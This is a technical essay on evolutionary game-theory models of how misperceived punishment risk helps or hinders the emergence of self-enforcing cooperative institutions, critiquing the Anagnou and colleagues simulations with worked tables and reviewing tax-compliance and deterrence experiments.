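A shared bias obviously moves the threshold, but the effect is less obvious when some agents overestimate the expected cost of free-riding and others underestimate it. Anagnou and colleagues give each agent its own multiplier for this cost, drawn from a range of 0.25 to 4 in one set of simulations and 0.125 to 8 in another. They describe these errors as unbiased across the group, although the midpoint between 0.25 and 4 is 2.125, not 1.

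The replicator equation can't represent this, because it assumes an infinite population in which every follower of a strategy gets the same payoff. Anagnou and colleagues therefore use a finite population and a version of the Moran process. In the standard process, described in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, one agent at a time produces a copy of itself that replaces a randomly chosen agent, and more successful agents are more likely to reproduce. In their version, agents switch strategies by the copying rule with γ from the first section, and occasionally try one at random.

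The copying rule printed in the 2025 paper has a sign reversed, so agents would prefer to copy those who do worse. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* gives the usual form, in which agents prefer to copy those who do better. The reversed sign is almost certainly a misprint, because a group of free-riders would not be stable under the printed rule.

In the simulations, the group moved toward cooperation from a larger set of mixes when there was noise, and the wider range of errors enlarged that set further. Anagnou and colleagues say that noise "drastically reduces" the number of cooperators a group needs, but they present the result as maps and don't give a figure for the new threshold.

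To get an idea of its size, suppose that γ is 1, and that half the agents multiply the cost of free-riding by 4 while the other half divide it by 4. The table gives the chance that a free-rider who meets an ordinary contributor will copy them. When this chance is above 50 percent, contributors become more common, because free-riders copy contributors more often than contributors copy free-riders.

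| Monitors in the group | No errors | Errors of 4 times either way | Errors of 8 times either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 5% | 32% | 39% | 50% |
| 10% | 38% | 51% | 62% |
| 20% | 50% | 64% | 65% |
| 40% | 73% | 69% | 66% |

Without errors, contributors start to become more common when 20 percent of agents are monitors. This threshold falls to just under 10 percent with fourfold errors and to about 5 percent, or one monitor in a group of 20, with eightfold errors. When 40 percent of agents are monitors, noise makes free-riders slightly less likely to switch to contributing, but contributing still prevails.

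The top row matters most for the bootstrapping problem. With no monitors, the true cost of free-riding is zero, and zero multiplied by 4 or 8 is still zero, so proportional errors have no effect. A group made up entirely of free-riders also has no contributors or monitors to copy, so the first ones have to appear by chance or come from outside. Anagnou and colleagues acknowledge that noise doesn't completely solve the problem, but say it makes a chance event more likely to be enough to start cooperation.

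This result is more modest than the paper's opening idea that people might create an institution by wrongly believing it already exists. In these simulations, agents can overestimate the power of a few monitors, but only if those monitors actually exist.

### Why errors in both directions don't cancel out

Anagnou and colleagues explain the result by noting that perceived punishment can't fall below zero. With one monitor in 20, the penalty for free-riding is 0.25. An agent who divides this by 4 is wrong by about 0.19, while one who multiplies it by 4 is wrong by 0.75. They argue that underestimates near zero can't be large enough to do much damage. When there are many monitors, no similar upper limit restricts overestimates.

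The arithmetic is correct, but the same pattern holds in groups with more monitors. With ten monitors in a group of 20, free-riding costs 2.5. One of the same two agents underestimates this by 1.875 and the other overestimates it by 7.5, which is still four times as large an error.

The number of monitors does change which errors can cross the break-even point, here a cost of 1. In the table, noise helps at 10 percent monitors because free-riding really costs 0.5, so only overestimates can cross that point. Noise does a little harm at 40 percent, where the real cost is 2 and only underestimates can cross it.

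### Adding errors instead of multiplying

Anagnou and colleagues also tried absolute noise, where an agent adds a random amount to the cost of free-riding. The amount ranged from −8 to 8 in one set of simulations and from −16 to 16 in another.

These errors are large compared with the true cost, which can't exceed 5 even if every agent is a monitor, and is 2 in a stable cooperative group. An agent who subtracts 8 from a cost of 2 treats punishment as a reward of 6, six times the cost of contributing. With the same copying rule as before and errors spread evenly over each range, the chance that a free-rider copies a contributor is as follows.

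| Monitors in the group | No errors | Errors of up to 8 | Errors of up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 44% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% | 56% | 53% |
| 100% | 98% | 75% | 62% |

The threshold stays at 20 percent because equal errors in both directions balance there. But the group is much less likely to stay on either side of it. Free-riders become more willing to contribute when nobody enforces the rules, and contributors become more willing to free-ride when enforcement is strong.

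This agrees with the simulations, in which the maps became more mixed and groups could jump between very different states. Anagnou and colleagues point out that such jumps could get a group out of free-riding but could also destroy a working institution. The group would need a way to reduce the noise once it had started to cooperate.

They conclude that proportional and absolute noise have different kinds of effect. Their absolute errors were also far larger, so the simulations alone can't show whether the type of noise or its size explains the difference. The calculation supports their main point, since evenly spread absolute errors leave the threshold at 20 percent whatever their size. Smaller absolute errors would only disturb the group less. With errors of up to 0.5, for example, the figures in the table would hardly differ from those with no errors.

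### A possible chain reaction

Anagnou and colleagues suggest how noise might help an institution get started. The people who most overestimate punishment join first. This makes the institution stronger, which convinces people with less exaggerated fears to join too, and so on until most of the group has joined.

In a group of 4 monitors and 16 free-riders, each monitor loses 1.3 units and each free-rider loses 1, leaving aside the share of the pool that everyone gets. Free-riders who know their true loss therefore have no reason to become monitors, but one who thinks it is 1.5 would rather switch. If two free-riders make this mistake and switch, the group has 6 monitors and the true loss from free-riding rises to 1.5. Even free-riders who perceive the loss correctly then do better by switching.

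The chain reaction depends on frightened people becoming monitors when they join, because people who contribute without monitoring don't frighten anyone else. If the two had become ordinary contributors, there would still be only 4 monitors, and free-riding would still cost 1. The monitors' pay would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, because more people would be paying into the pool, but that wouldn't cover checks that cost 0.5.

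Misperception can also reduce the number of monitors. In the group with 6 monitors, a monitor who thinks the loss from free-riding is half its actual size would put it at 0.75 and prefer to free-ride. If two monitors made this mistake, the group would be back to 4 monitors.

Anagnou and colleagues suggest the chain reaction as a possible explanation but didn't simulate it. In their simulations, punishment becomes more likely as the number of monitors grows, but the maps show only the average direction of change for each mix. To test the idea, they would need to follow individual agents with lasting beliefs and see whether those who overestimate punishment join first. They recommend agent-based models, which simulate each agent separately, for this.

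### How far the result goes

Anagnou and colleagues conclude from these results that giving people more accurate information could make them less likely to form an institution. They extend this to voting and protest, where people who knew exactly how little difference they made might stay home. They also consider corrupt institutions, whose monitors keep the common pool for themselves, and argue that members there would do better to combine their estimates, find out how strong the monitors really are, and resist together.

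The advice against accuracy holds only for groups below the threshold, as the bottom rows of both noise tables indicate. Anagnou and colleagues cite other models in which overconfident individuals do better than accurate ones but harm the group. Here, as in the token game, the person who makes the mistake loses by it. If agents could copy each other's risk judgments as well as strategies, the exaggerated fears might die out before the institution became established. The model keeps the errors fixed, and Anagnou and colleagues leave their evolution to later work.

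The size of the benefit would depend on details that the paper reports inconsistently or not at all. The table of settings gives a group size of 20, but the description of the noise gives 40, and random events push a smaller group across the threshold more easily. The paper gives no values for γ or for how often agents try a random strategy. Both could matter because, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains, even a strategy that always does worse than another can strongly affect the outcome when payoffs have little influence on copying.

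Later versions don't settle these points. The paper appears in the COIN workshop's *technical programme* for 2025. A revised text adds a remark that overestimates outweigh underestimates and a passage on groupthink, but it keeps the same equations and settings. A two-page follow-up, *The Institution Bootstrapping Problem and Some Counter-Intuitive Solutions* (2025), restates the argument.

The agents misjudge only the cost of free-riding, though real people could also misjudge the cost of contributing or monitoring. When agents compare payoffs, the misjudged cost replaces the true one, so an agent who wrongly expects to lose 2 units behaves exactly like one who has lost 2. Anagnou and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the difference between misperceived and truly random punishment may be why Salahshour and colleagues found that noise reduced contributions.

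## Does the gain come from noise or from hidden overestimation?

Anagnou and colleagues found that cooperation starts more easily when all agents overestimate punishment, and also when some overestimate it and others underestimate it. They call the second result surprising because they believe the errors cancel out, with "no skew" across the population. But errors that multiply a cost don't necessarily cancel out, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely.

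Suppose free-riding costs 1 unit, but half the agents perceive half that cost and the other half perceive double. As many agents underestimate the cost as overestimate it, so a multiplier of 1 counts as the median. But the perceived costs of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, because the overestimates are off by 1 unit and the underestimates by only 0.5. If bias means the average error, as Kahneman defined it, this group is biased upward by 25 percent.

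### What the published ranges imply

The 2025 paper isn't fully consistent about how it sampled its multipliers, which ranged from 0.25 to 4 or from 0.125 to 8. Its formula gives a uniform distribution over the range, but the text says that the draws were "centred at one" and that agents were equally likely to guess too high or too low. The paper names the simulation library, EGTtools, but doesn't link to the model's own code.

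The wording allows three ways of drawing the multipliers. The average for each follows from the ranges, and the share of agents who overestimate is in brackets.

| How the multipliers are spread | Range 0.25 to 4 | Range 0.125 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the whole range | 2.125 (80%) | 4.06 (89%) |
| Half of them evenly below 1, half evenly above 1 | 1.56 (50%) | 2.53 (50%) |
| Evenly on a ratio scale | 1.35 (50%) | 1.89 (50%) |

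In the middle row, multipliers between 0.25 and 1 average 0.625, those between 1 and 4 average 2.5, and the midpoint of these two averages is 1.56. On a ratio scale, a multiplier is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. The average is then the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its ends, which is 3.75 / 2.77, or about 1.35.

If values were spread evenly across the whole range, four agents in five would overestimate, which contradicts the statement about equal chances. The other two methods fit that statement, but their averages are well above 1. Chance in the sampling can't explain this either, because with 40 draws, half on each side of 1, the average would typically fall within about 0.2 of 1.56.

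So the average agent overestimates punishment under all these methods, and the overestimate grows as the range widens. Anagnou and colleagues report that a wider range helped cooperation more, which they attribute to more diverse perceptions. But diversity and average overestimation rose together in their simulations, so we can't separate their effects on cooperation.

Drawing half the multipliers uniformly from 0.25 to 1 and half from 1 to 4 gives an average of 1.56. This is slightly more than the 1.5 used in the openly biased run, where that bias alone lowered the threshold from 20 to 13.3 percent.

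### Whether the mean or the median matters

An average overestimate lowers the threshold only if the average drives behavior. In the copying rule, whether it does depends on γ, the weight agents give to differences in payoff.

When γ is small, the chance of copying stays close to 50 percent and rises almost in a straight line with the perceived difference. Large overestimates of the cost therefore count for more than small underestimates, and the mean sets the threshold. When γ is very large, agents always copy whoever seems to be doing better, even by a tiny amount. Someone who greatly overestimates the cost is then no more likely to switch than someone who overestimates it slightly. Only the number of agents who see each option as better matters, so the median sets the threshold.

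The table gives the share of monitors at which free-riders and ordinary contributors are equally likely to copy each other, calculated with the payoffs from the 2025 paper.

| Multipliers | Very small γ | γ = 1 | Very large γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.56 for everyone | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.25 to 4, half on each side of 1 | 12.8% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 to 4, evenly on a ratio scale | 14.8% | 15.2% | 20% |
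| 0.25 to 4, evenly across the range | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The second and third rows have the same average overestimation. The mixed group needs as many monitors as the group in which everybody makes the same mistake when γ is very small, and more when γ is larger, because extra fear doesn't change the behavior of agents who already fear punishment enough to switch. In this calculation, the whole improvement comes from average overestimation, and the spread of opinion reduces it.

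The paper doesn't report γ, but its simulations showed cooperation starting from more mixes, so Anagnou and colleagues probably didn't combine a very large γ with a median of 1. A simpler possibility is that their program averaged the draws before comparing payoffs, in which case the mean would set the threshold whatever the value of γ.

Their own explanation points to the same cause. They argue that unbiased noise has a biased effect because agents can overestimate a small cost by more than they can underestimate it. But this asymmetry makes the noise itself biased. In the earlier example with one monitor in 20, the two errors of −0.19 and +0.75 average +0.28.

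The difference also affects the paper's advice that people living under a corrupt institution pool their estimates of its strength by "taking the mean/median". With half-and-half sampling, the median would be about right, but the mean would make the monitors look 56 percent stronger than they are and could discourage people from resisting.

### A fairer test

A modeler could isolate the effect of noise by drawing multipliers uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. The mean and median are then both 1, so the noise leaves the average perceived cost unchanged. A range of 0 to 2 would also work, and is the widest range centered on 1 that never turns punishment into a reward. With γ at 1, a free-rider who meets an ordinary contributor will copy them with the following probability.

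| Monitors in the group | No errors | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 to 4, half on each side of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 73% | 72% | 68% | 75% |

The balance point stays at 20 percent monitors under both fair ranges. Under the copying rule, a payoff lead raises the chance of copying as much as an equal deficit lowers it, and at 20 percent monitors every overestimate is offset by an equally large underestimate. Away from that point, noise slightly reduces the advantage of whichever strategy is winning. The effect is easier to see when payoffs matter more. With γ at 5 and multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5, noise raises the chance of copying a contributor from 22 to 27 percent when 15 percent of agents are monitors, but lowers it from 78 to 68 percent when 25 percent are.

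A small group would therefore be somewhat more likely to cross the threshold by chance, in either direction. Absolute noise had much the same effect in the original simulations, though the errors there were far larger.

One could object that the multipliers in this test, which lie between 0 and 2, vary less than the original ones, which lie between 0.25 and 4. To keep the lopsided shape of the original noise, a modeler can draw half the multipliers on each side of 1, as before, and then divide them all by 1.56. The average is then 1, but the median falls to 0.64, so most agents underestimate the cost of free-riding. The threshold stays at 20 percent when γ is very small, rises to 20.4 percent when γ is 1, and approaches 31 percent when γ is very large. Proportional noise with a correct average can therefore make cooperation harder to start.

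Which version is more realistic depends on how people misjudge risk. If they are as likely to quadruple a risk as to quarter it, their errors produce overestimation on average, and the 2025 model is right to include it. Anagnou and colleagues don't cite evidence for this pattern. They rely on studies of collective intelligence, in which individual errors even out into an accurate group estimate, but a group's median can be accurate even when its mean is far too high.

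### A floor at zero

Noise that raises some estimates and lowers others can also cause overestimation on average, because nobody can believe that a chance of punishment is below zero. Suppose the true chance is 0.05 and people's errors are spread evenly between −0.20 and +0.20. If estimates could be negative, they would range from −0.15 to 0.25 and average 0.05. If everyone with a negative estimate says zero instead, the average rises to 0.078, which is more than 50% above the true chance.

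| True chance of punishment | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.113 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.922 |

The effect disappears once the true chance is at least as large as the largest error. Near certainty it reverses, because estimates can't exceed 1 either. People would seem to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, like agents with the reversed-S curve, even though their underlying errors are unbiased.

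But a higher average estimate doesn't necessarily change what people do. In the token game, an agent contributes if the perceived chance of a 40-token sanction is above 0.30. The floor raises negative estimates to zero, but agents with those estimates free-ride either way.

A floor at zero matters much more in the copying model, where the size of the perceived cost affects the chance of switching. The paper describes no floor in its simulations with absolute noise. In the milder of the two sets, errors reach 8 units in either direction. If the group had no monitors and each agent treated a negative cost as zero, the average perceived cost of free-riding would be 2 units, although the true cost is zero. With γ at 1, free-riders would copy contributors 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent without the floor. Contributing would then spread without enforcement, because of a floor that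 a programmer might add just to avoid impossible values.

### When unbiased noise does help

The argument so far applies to agents who copy each other. The result can change if agents act on their own lasting beliefs, as they do in the chain reaction that Anagnou and colleagues proposed but didn't simulate.

In a hypothetical large group of free-riders and monitors, with no ordinary contributors, monitoring costs 1.3 units after pay, and free-riding costs 5 units times the share of monitors. Agents who perceive these costs accurately are therefore better off monitoring only when monitors make up more than 26 percent of the group. But each agent multiplies the cost of free-riding by a permanent personal factor, and these factors are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Every round, each agent compares this perceived cost with 1.3 and picks the option with the lower cost.

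At 26 percent monitors, the two true costs are equal. Half the agents have a multiplier above 1 and choose to monitor, so the share of monitors jumps to 50 percent, and everyone joins in the following rounds. The new threshold is 20 percent, where the true cost of free-riding is 1 unit and exactly 20 percent of agents have a multiplier above 1.3. If slightly more than 20 percent monitor, the share grows in the next round, and if slightly fewer do, the group returns to free-riding.

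Here noise lowers the threshold from 26 to 20 percent even though agents do not overestimate on average. This happens because the group needs less than half of its members to monitor, and unbiased noise leads half of them to monitor at the point where accurate agents would be indifferent. If the threshold were 70 percent, the same noise would still lead only half of them to monitor at that point, and the institution would collapse.

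The 2025 conclusion of Anagnou and colleagues is therefore partly right. A model that uses only average beliefs can miss effects of the spread around the average, and the chain reaction could be one of them. Their simulations show that proportional errors of the kind they chose help cooperation start, but not that unbiased noise does. For agents who copy each other, the suggestion that accurate information could prevent an institution from forming would apply mainly to information that corrects an exaggerated fear.

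### Misreading other people's payoffs

*Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that are fixed and identical for everyone who follows a given strategy. The paper calls these mistakes errors, but in Kahneman's terms they are biases. Its model shows what happens when people misread the payoff from cooperating as well as the cost of free-riding.

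In the game, a cooperator pays *c* to give another player *b*, which is more than *c*, and a defector gives nothing. An institution rewards cooperators and fines defectors. The reward and the fine together add up to *u*, so with accurate agents cooperation spreads whenever *u* is greater than *c*. But before copying someone with the other strategy, agents misread that person's payoff. Cooperators see a defector's payoff multiplied by 1 − α, and defectors see a cooperator's payoff multiplied by 1 − β. With small γ, the direction of change depends on the sign of

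(2 − β) × cooperators' payoff − (2 − α) × defectors' payoff

If α and β are equal, both payoffs have the same multiplier, so cooperation still spreads only if *u* is greater than *c*, however large the shared error is. In the 2025 institution model, the multiplier applied to the cost of free-riding but not to the cost of contributing, so nothing offset it.

Unequal errors do change the outcome. The examples below use settings from the paper, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and the incentive split equally between rewards and fines.

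| Cooperators see defectors' payoffs as | Defectors see cooperators' payoffs as | Incentive *u* | Outcome without errors | Outcome with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% too small | 50% too small | 0.8 | all defect | all defect |
| 50% too small | 10% too small | 0.8 | all defect | all cooperate if more than 67.5% do at the start, otherwise all defect |
| 50% too small | 70% too small | 1.1 | all cooperate | a stable mix with 60% cooperators |

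In the middle row, most payoffs are positive when cooperation is common, and cooperators who see only half of a defector's payoff have little reason to switch. When nearly everyone defects, both payoffs are negative, and seeing only half of a defector's loss makes defecting look better. The error therefore protects cooperation once it is common but makes it harder to start. The institution would have to offer about 1.12 in this case and 1.21 in the bottom row to guarantee full cooperation from any starting mix, compared with 1 without errors.

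Wang and colleagues also report that errors can make incentives cheaper, and they too call this counterintuitive. They measure cost by adding up the square of the institution's spending until cooperation reaches a target level. When everyone has the same error β, the cost is 2 / (2 − β) times what it would be without errors. If everyone sees other people's payoffs as 50 percent too high, β is −0.5 and the cost falls by 20 percent. If everyone sees them as 50 percent too low, the cost rises by a third. Exaggeration speeds up copying, so the institution doesn't have to pay for as long. The largest saving their algorithm found comes when cooperators see defectors earning nothing and defectors see cooperators earning twice their actual payoff. Both errors favor cooperation, so this saving also comes from the direction of the errors.

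### Can exaggerated caution last?

If cooperation depends on people fearing punishment too much, that fear has to persist even though agents who act on it earn less than free-riders when monitors are rare.

Patrzyk and Takac (2017), in *Cognitive adaptations to criminal justice lead to "paranoid" norm obedience*, describe conditions under which caution can last. Their simulated agents must judge whether a situation is anonymous or whether somebody could catch them breaking a norm. Selection against norm violators made the agents extremely sensitive to the chance of being caught. They often mistook anonymous situations for observed ones and obeyed out of fear, without needing moral motivation or concern for others. Cooperation increased with the number of interactions that were actually observed and with the strength of punishment, but most of all with agents' uncertainty about whether they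 were being observed.

The reasoning resembles the logic of a smoke detector, which is set to go off too easily because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. In the token game, a player loses 12 tokens by obeying when nobody is watching and a net 28 by free-riding when someone is, so the break-even probability of being watched is only 30 percent.

Suppose observers are present in 40 percent of situations. Agents who can always tell when they are observed will contribute only in those situations. Agents who can't tell at all will contribute every time. If each contribution counts as a guess that somebody was watching, they will be wrong 60 percent of the time, even though they may know that the chance is 40 percent. Agents can therefore behave in a way that looks paranoid without overestimating the chance of being watched. If observers are present in only 20 percent of situations,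 the same uncertainty reduces contributions, because agents who can tell contribute in that 20 percent and agents who can't tell never contribute.

This kind of caution can evolve because it benefits the individual, but it does so only where punishment is already common or severe enough. It could help sustain an institution, or carry over when people who grew up under strict enforcement form a new group. It doesn't explain why agents who have always lived among free-riders would fear monitors who are very rare.

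## Do people cooperate more when the chance of punishment is unknown or misjudged?

In the token game, variation in people's estimates of punishment increases cooperation when enforcement is too weak to sustain it and reduces cooperation when enforcement is just strong enough. An experiment testing this on people would have to change how much their estimates differ while keeping the actual punishment and the average estimate constant. The closest experiments instead hide the chance of punishment from everyone, which creates ambiguity and only incidentally causes any differences in people's estimates.

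Many of these experiments are about tax. As Fonseca and Myles explain in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, evasion is illegal, so researchers can rarely observe it directly, and people are unlikely to answer questions about it truthfully.

### Hiding the odds

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 chances to break a rule. In each round, a student started with 40 shekels (about $8) and could either keep them by doing nothing or break the rule to get another 30, at the risk of being caught and fined. At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random for payment, and students tossed a coin or rolled a ten-sided die to see whether they had been caught.

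In some rounds, students knew the exact chance of a fine, such as 30 percent. In others, they knew that the chance was equally likely to be 20 or 40 percent. Only the remaining rounds involved ambiguity, because students knew that the chance was either 20 or 40 percent but not how likely each was.

The table shows how many of the 44 students broke the rule when the size of the fine was known.

| Average chance and size of fine | Average gain from breaking the rule | Exact chance | Even odds of two chances | Unknown odds of two chances |
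|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 60 shekels | 24 | 37 | 30 | 32 |
| 30% chance of 50 shekels | 15 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| 50% chance of 45 shekels | 7.5 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| All three (out of 132) | | 75 | 60 | 52 |

Students broke the rule 57 percent of the time when they knew the exact chance of punishment, 45 percent when it was equally likely to be either of two values, and 39 percent when they didn't know those odds. They were also more cautious when the size of the fine was uncertain. When they didn't know the odds for either the chance of punishment or the size of the fine, they broke the rule 23 percent of the time (31 of 132).

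The drop from 75 to 60 is strange because a student who breaks the rule still faces the same fine with the same overall probability: half of 20 percent plus half of 40 percent is 30 percent. A dislike of risk therefore can't explain the drop. Baker and colleagues consider this the result that conflicts most with standard theory. The students apparently didn't combine the two stages into a single probability.

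The drop from 60 to 52, which is due to ambiguity, is less certain. It comes almost entirely from the middle row, and in the top row slightly more students broke the rule when the odds were unknown. Across the whole experiment, the difference between the exact chance and the two vaguer versions was statistically clear (p < 0.01), but the difference between the two vaguer versions was marginal (p = 0.07).

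One of the three researchers had predicted the opposite. People often gamble to avoid a sure loss. For example, more people choose a 25 percent chance of losing $20 than a certain loss of $5. If the students had thought of fines as losses, they should have preferred uncertain fines to certain ones. Baker and colleagues think the students instead saw the fine as a reduction in their 30-shekel gain, and people tend to be cautious about gains. Players in the token game might think similarly, since a lone free-rider who pays a 40-token sanction still finishes the round with 4 tokens.

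When students knew the size of the fine, breaking the rule was profitable on average under any belief consistent with what they had been told. With fines of 60, 50 and 45 shekels, rule-breaking would lose money on average only if the chance of punishment exceeded 50, 60 and 67 percent, respectively. The highest chances the students could face were 15, 40 and 60 percent, so a student who cared only about average income would always have broken the rule. The result therefore doesn't show that misjudged odds made rule-breaking look unprofitable. The extra caution must have come from students who disliked the gamble or the vagueness, whereas the agents in the model by Anagnou and colleagues respond only to the cost they perceive.

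The experiment also had no public good, so nobody else lost anything when a student broke the rule. Because every student saw all the versions, the vague ones may have looked worse by comparison.

### Caution or a higher estimate?

Students who didn't know the chance of punishment may have assumed it was the higher of the two possible values. If they all did, they would have expected average gains of 21, 10 and 3 shekels from breaking the rule, instead of 24, 15 and 7.5.

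The results for exact chances roughly show how students respond to gains of that size. If the number who break the rule changes linearly with the average gain, suspicion alone would have led about 33, 17 and 8 students to break it, or 58 in total. The actual numbers were 32, 15 and 5. Suspicion could account for about three quarters of the drop from 75 to 52. This calculation ignores the differences in the size of the fines, but it shows that a bias shared by all the students could look much like a dislike of ambiguity. Such a bias doesn't explain the caution of students who knew that the two chances were equally likely.

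The same question comes up when the size of the fine is unclear. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* describes a card game in which players could lie but might have to pay a fine. Players who knew only the smallest or the largest possible fine lied less than those with unambiguous information. This could be because vague information changes the fine people in general expect, or because people who dislike ambiguity expect their own fine to be higher than the average violator's. To test these explanations, the researchers ran additional treatments in which they also asked players about their beliefs.

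Whatever its cause, caution has a different effect from scattered estimates when enforcement is strong. In the token game, for example, the break-even probability is 0.30, and agents who hear only a range might act as if the true chance of punishment lay 70 percent of the way from the bottom of the range to the top.

| True chance | Everyone knows it | Everyone hears a range of 0.15 either side | Half guess 0.15 too low, half 0.15 too high |
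|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% contribute | 100% contribute | 50% contribute |
| 0.35 | 100% contribute | 100% contribute | 50% contribute |

In the top row, the range is 0.10 to 0.40, so the cautious agents act as if the chance of punishment were 0.31 and contribute. They also contribute in the bottom row, where they act as if it were 0.41. Perception noise increases contributions in the top row but reduces them in the bottom row.

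The top row covers experiments in which breaking the rule earns more on average than following it, such as the one by Baker and colleagues. In these experiments, either ambiguity or perception noise can increase compliance. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would also need a version in which following the rule already earns more.

### Evidence from tax experiments

Baker and colleagues suggested that authorities could make use of people's dislike of uncertainty. If unclear odds of punishment deter more people, an authority could get the same compliance with fewer checks or smaller penalties. For example, it might publicize short bursts of random stops for drunk driving, or random audits for securities fraud. They expected little moral objection because, although people resent it when chance decides which of two offenders gets the larger fine for the same offense, they mind less if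 the police choose at random which half of reported crimes to investigate thoroughly.

Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, used an experiment about paying tax to test whether authorities could exploit people's dislike of ambiguity. They found at best weak evidence that people disliked ambiguity, and concluded that the idea had little support.

The probability of punishment also changed during the experiment. Participants responded to the change much as standard theory predicts when they knew the probability, but hardly responded when it was ambiguous.

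If the same is true in groups that enforce their own rules, hidden odds of punishment could make it harder for an institution to get started. In the model by Anagnou and colleagues, contributing becomes worthwhile once more than 20 percent of the group are monitors. An increase from 10 to 30 percent would persuade free-riders who could see how much more likely punishment had become, but those with only a vague idea of the odds might carry on as before. People in a well-run institution might also be slow to notice that it had lost half its monitors. This is only a guess, because Salmon and Shniderman didn't study a self-enforcing group.

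### How wrong are people's estimates?

Outside the laboratory, few taxpayers know how likely an audit is. According to Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014), people's guesses are often wrong by a factor of about ten.

In the token game, errors that large would greatly change how many players contribute. Suppose the true chance of a 40-token sanction is 0.05, and half the players guess ten times too high while the other half guess ten times too low. The first half believe the chance is 0.50, so they contribute, although nobody would if they all knew the true chance. The average guess is about 0.25, five times the true chance.

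If the true chance of punishment is 0.60, players can underestimate it tenfold, at 0.06, but they can't overestimate it tenfold because no probability is above 1. If half the players guess 0.06, they will free-ride. If the other half believe punishment is certain, 50 percent of players contribute, compared with 100 percent if they all knew the true chance. The average guess is then 0.53, slightly below the true chance.

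The survey by Kleck and colleagues on burglary and murder fits this pattern, but two crimes are too few to show that people always overestimate small risks.

Choo and colleagues point out that pessimism could help explain why so many people pay their taxes. Taxpayers who think the audit rate is probably very high have good reason to be honest. But high compliance doesn't prove that people are pessimistic, because some pay out of a sense of duty.

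Barnum and Nagin describe earlier research that splits perceived risk into two parts. One part reflects a person's biases, personality and private information. The other depends on the visible features of the situation, and people adjust to these consistently. For example, one driver might put the chance of a speeding ticket at 10 percent on an empty road and 20 percent when a patrol car is nearby. A more anxious driver might say 40 and 50 percent, starting higher but raising the estimate by the same 10 points.

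If the personal part lasts, some people will always fear punishment more than others, as the chain reaction proposed by Anagnou and colleagues requires. The effect of a person's error also depends on whether it adds to the risk or multiplies it. The anxious driver above always adds 30 percentage points. A driver who multiplied every risk by four would go from 40 to 80 percent when the patrol car appeared. In the institution model, errors that multiply the risk have no effect when there are no monitors, but errors that add to it do.

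### Telling people the truth

Suppose a tax authority tells some people the true chance of an audit and compares what they pay with what others pay. Lower compliance among those who were told doesn't prove that people had overestimated the risk, nor does higher compliance prove that they had underestimated it.

Suppose the true chance of punishment in the token game is 0.20, but half the players believe it is 0.05 and the other half believe it is 0.35. The average belief is correct, and half the players contribute. When they all learn the true chance, those who overestimated it stop contributing, and those who underestimated it still free-ride, because 0.20 is below the 0.30 needed to make them contribute. Contributions fall from 50 percent to zero. Someone who looked only at the contributions might conclude that players had overestimated the risk on average.

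The opposite can happen when enforcement is stronger. If the true chance of punishment is 0.40, but half the people believe it is 0.25 and half believe it is 0.55, the average belief is again correct, but telling everyone the true chance raises contributions from 50 to 100 percent.

Researchers therefore need to ask people for their estimates before and after they receive the information. They also need to compare a letter that gives the true odds with one that mentions audits but gives no odds, because any letter from a tax office reminds people that somebody may be checking.

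### Learning from one's own punishments

How people find out about a risk can affect whether they exaggerate it or play it down. Someone who reads that there is a 5 percent chance of a fine may give it too much weight. On the Prelec curve with λ = 0.8, a person treats 5 percent as if it were 9 percent. The person may remember the figure correctly and still worry about it more than the arithmetic justifies, so giving it too much weight doesn't necessarily mean holding a mistaken belief.

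Someone who learns only from experience may make the opposite mistake. Suppose many players free-ride for ten rounds, with a 5 percent chance of punishment each round, and then estimate that chance from how often they were fined.

| Fines in ten rounds | Share of players | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| One | 32% | 10% |
| Two or more | 9% | 20% or more |

The average estimate is still 5 percent, but most players have never paid a fine and believe there is no risk. The other 40 percent have been fined at least once and believe the risk is at least twice as high as it is. So when punishment is rare, most people can underestimate the risk even if the average estimate is correct. More experience helps, but slowly. After 50 rounds, 8 percent of players would still never have paid a fine.

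Suppose free-riding gains a player 12 tokens and the sanction is 200 tokens, which the player can pay from savings. Free-riding then breaks even on average when the chance of punishment is 6 percent. The table compares players who know the true chance, players who read it but give it too much weight, and players who rely on ten rounds of their own experience.

| True chance | Know it and weigh it correctly | Read it and give it too much weight | Learn from ten rounds |
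|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% contribute | 100% contribute | 40% contribute |
| 10% | 100% contribute | 100% contribute | 65% contribute |

When the true chance of a fine is 5 percent, players who read that figure act as if it were 9 percent. They expect to lose 18 tokens on average if they free-ride, so they contribute. Among players who learn from experience, 40 percent have paid at least one fine, and these players contribute too. When the true chance is 10 percent, 35 percent of the players who learn from experience have never paid a fine. They keep free-riding, even though contributing would now earn them more on average.

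The two groups of players who misjudge the risk face the same sanctions at the same odds. Rare punishments could therefore work well in an experiment that states the odds and badly in one where people discover the odds for themselves.

### What people do after a punishment

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) uses speed-camera records covering the full driving histories of more than a million cars over several years. It reports that after a driver received a ticket, the speeding rate fell by a third and the reoffending rate fell by 70 percent. Drivers responded immediately, and higher fines had only a limited additional effect.

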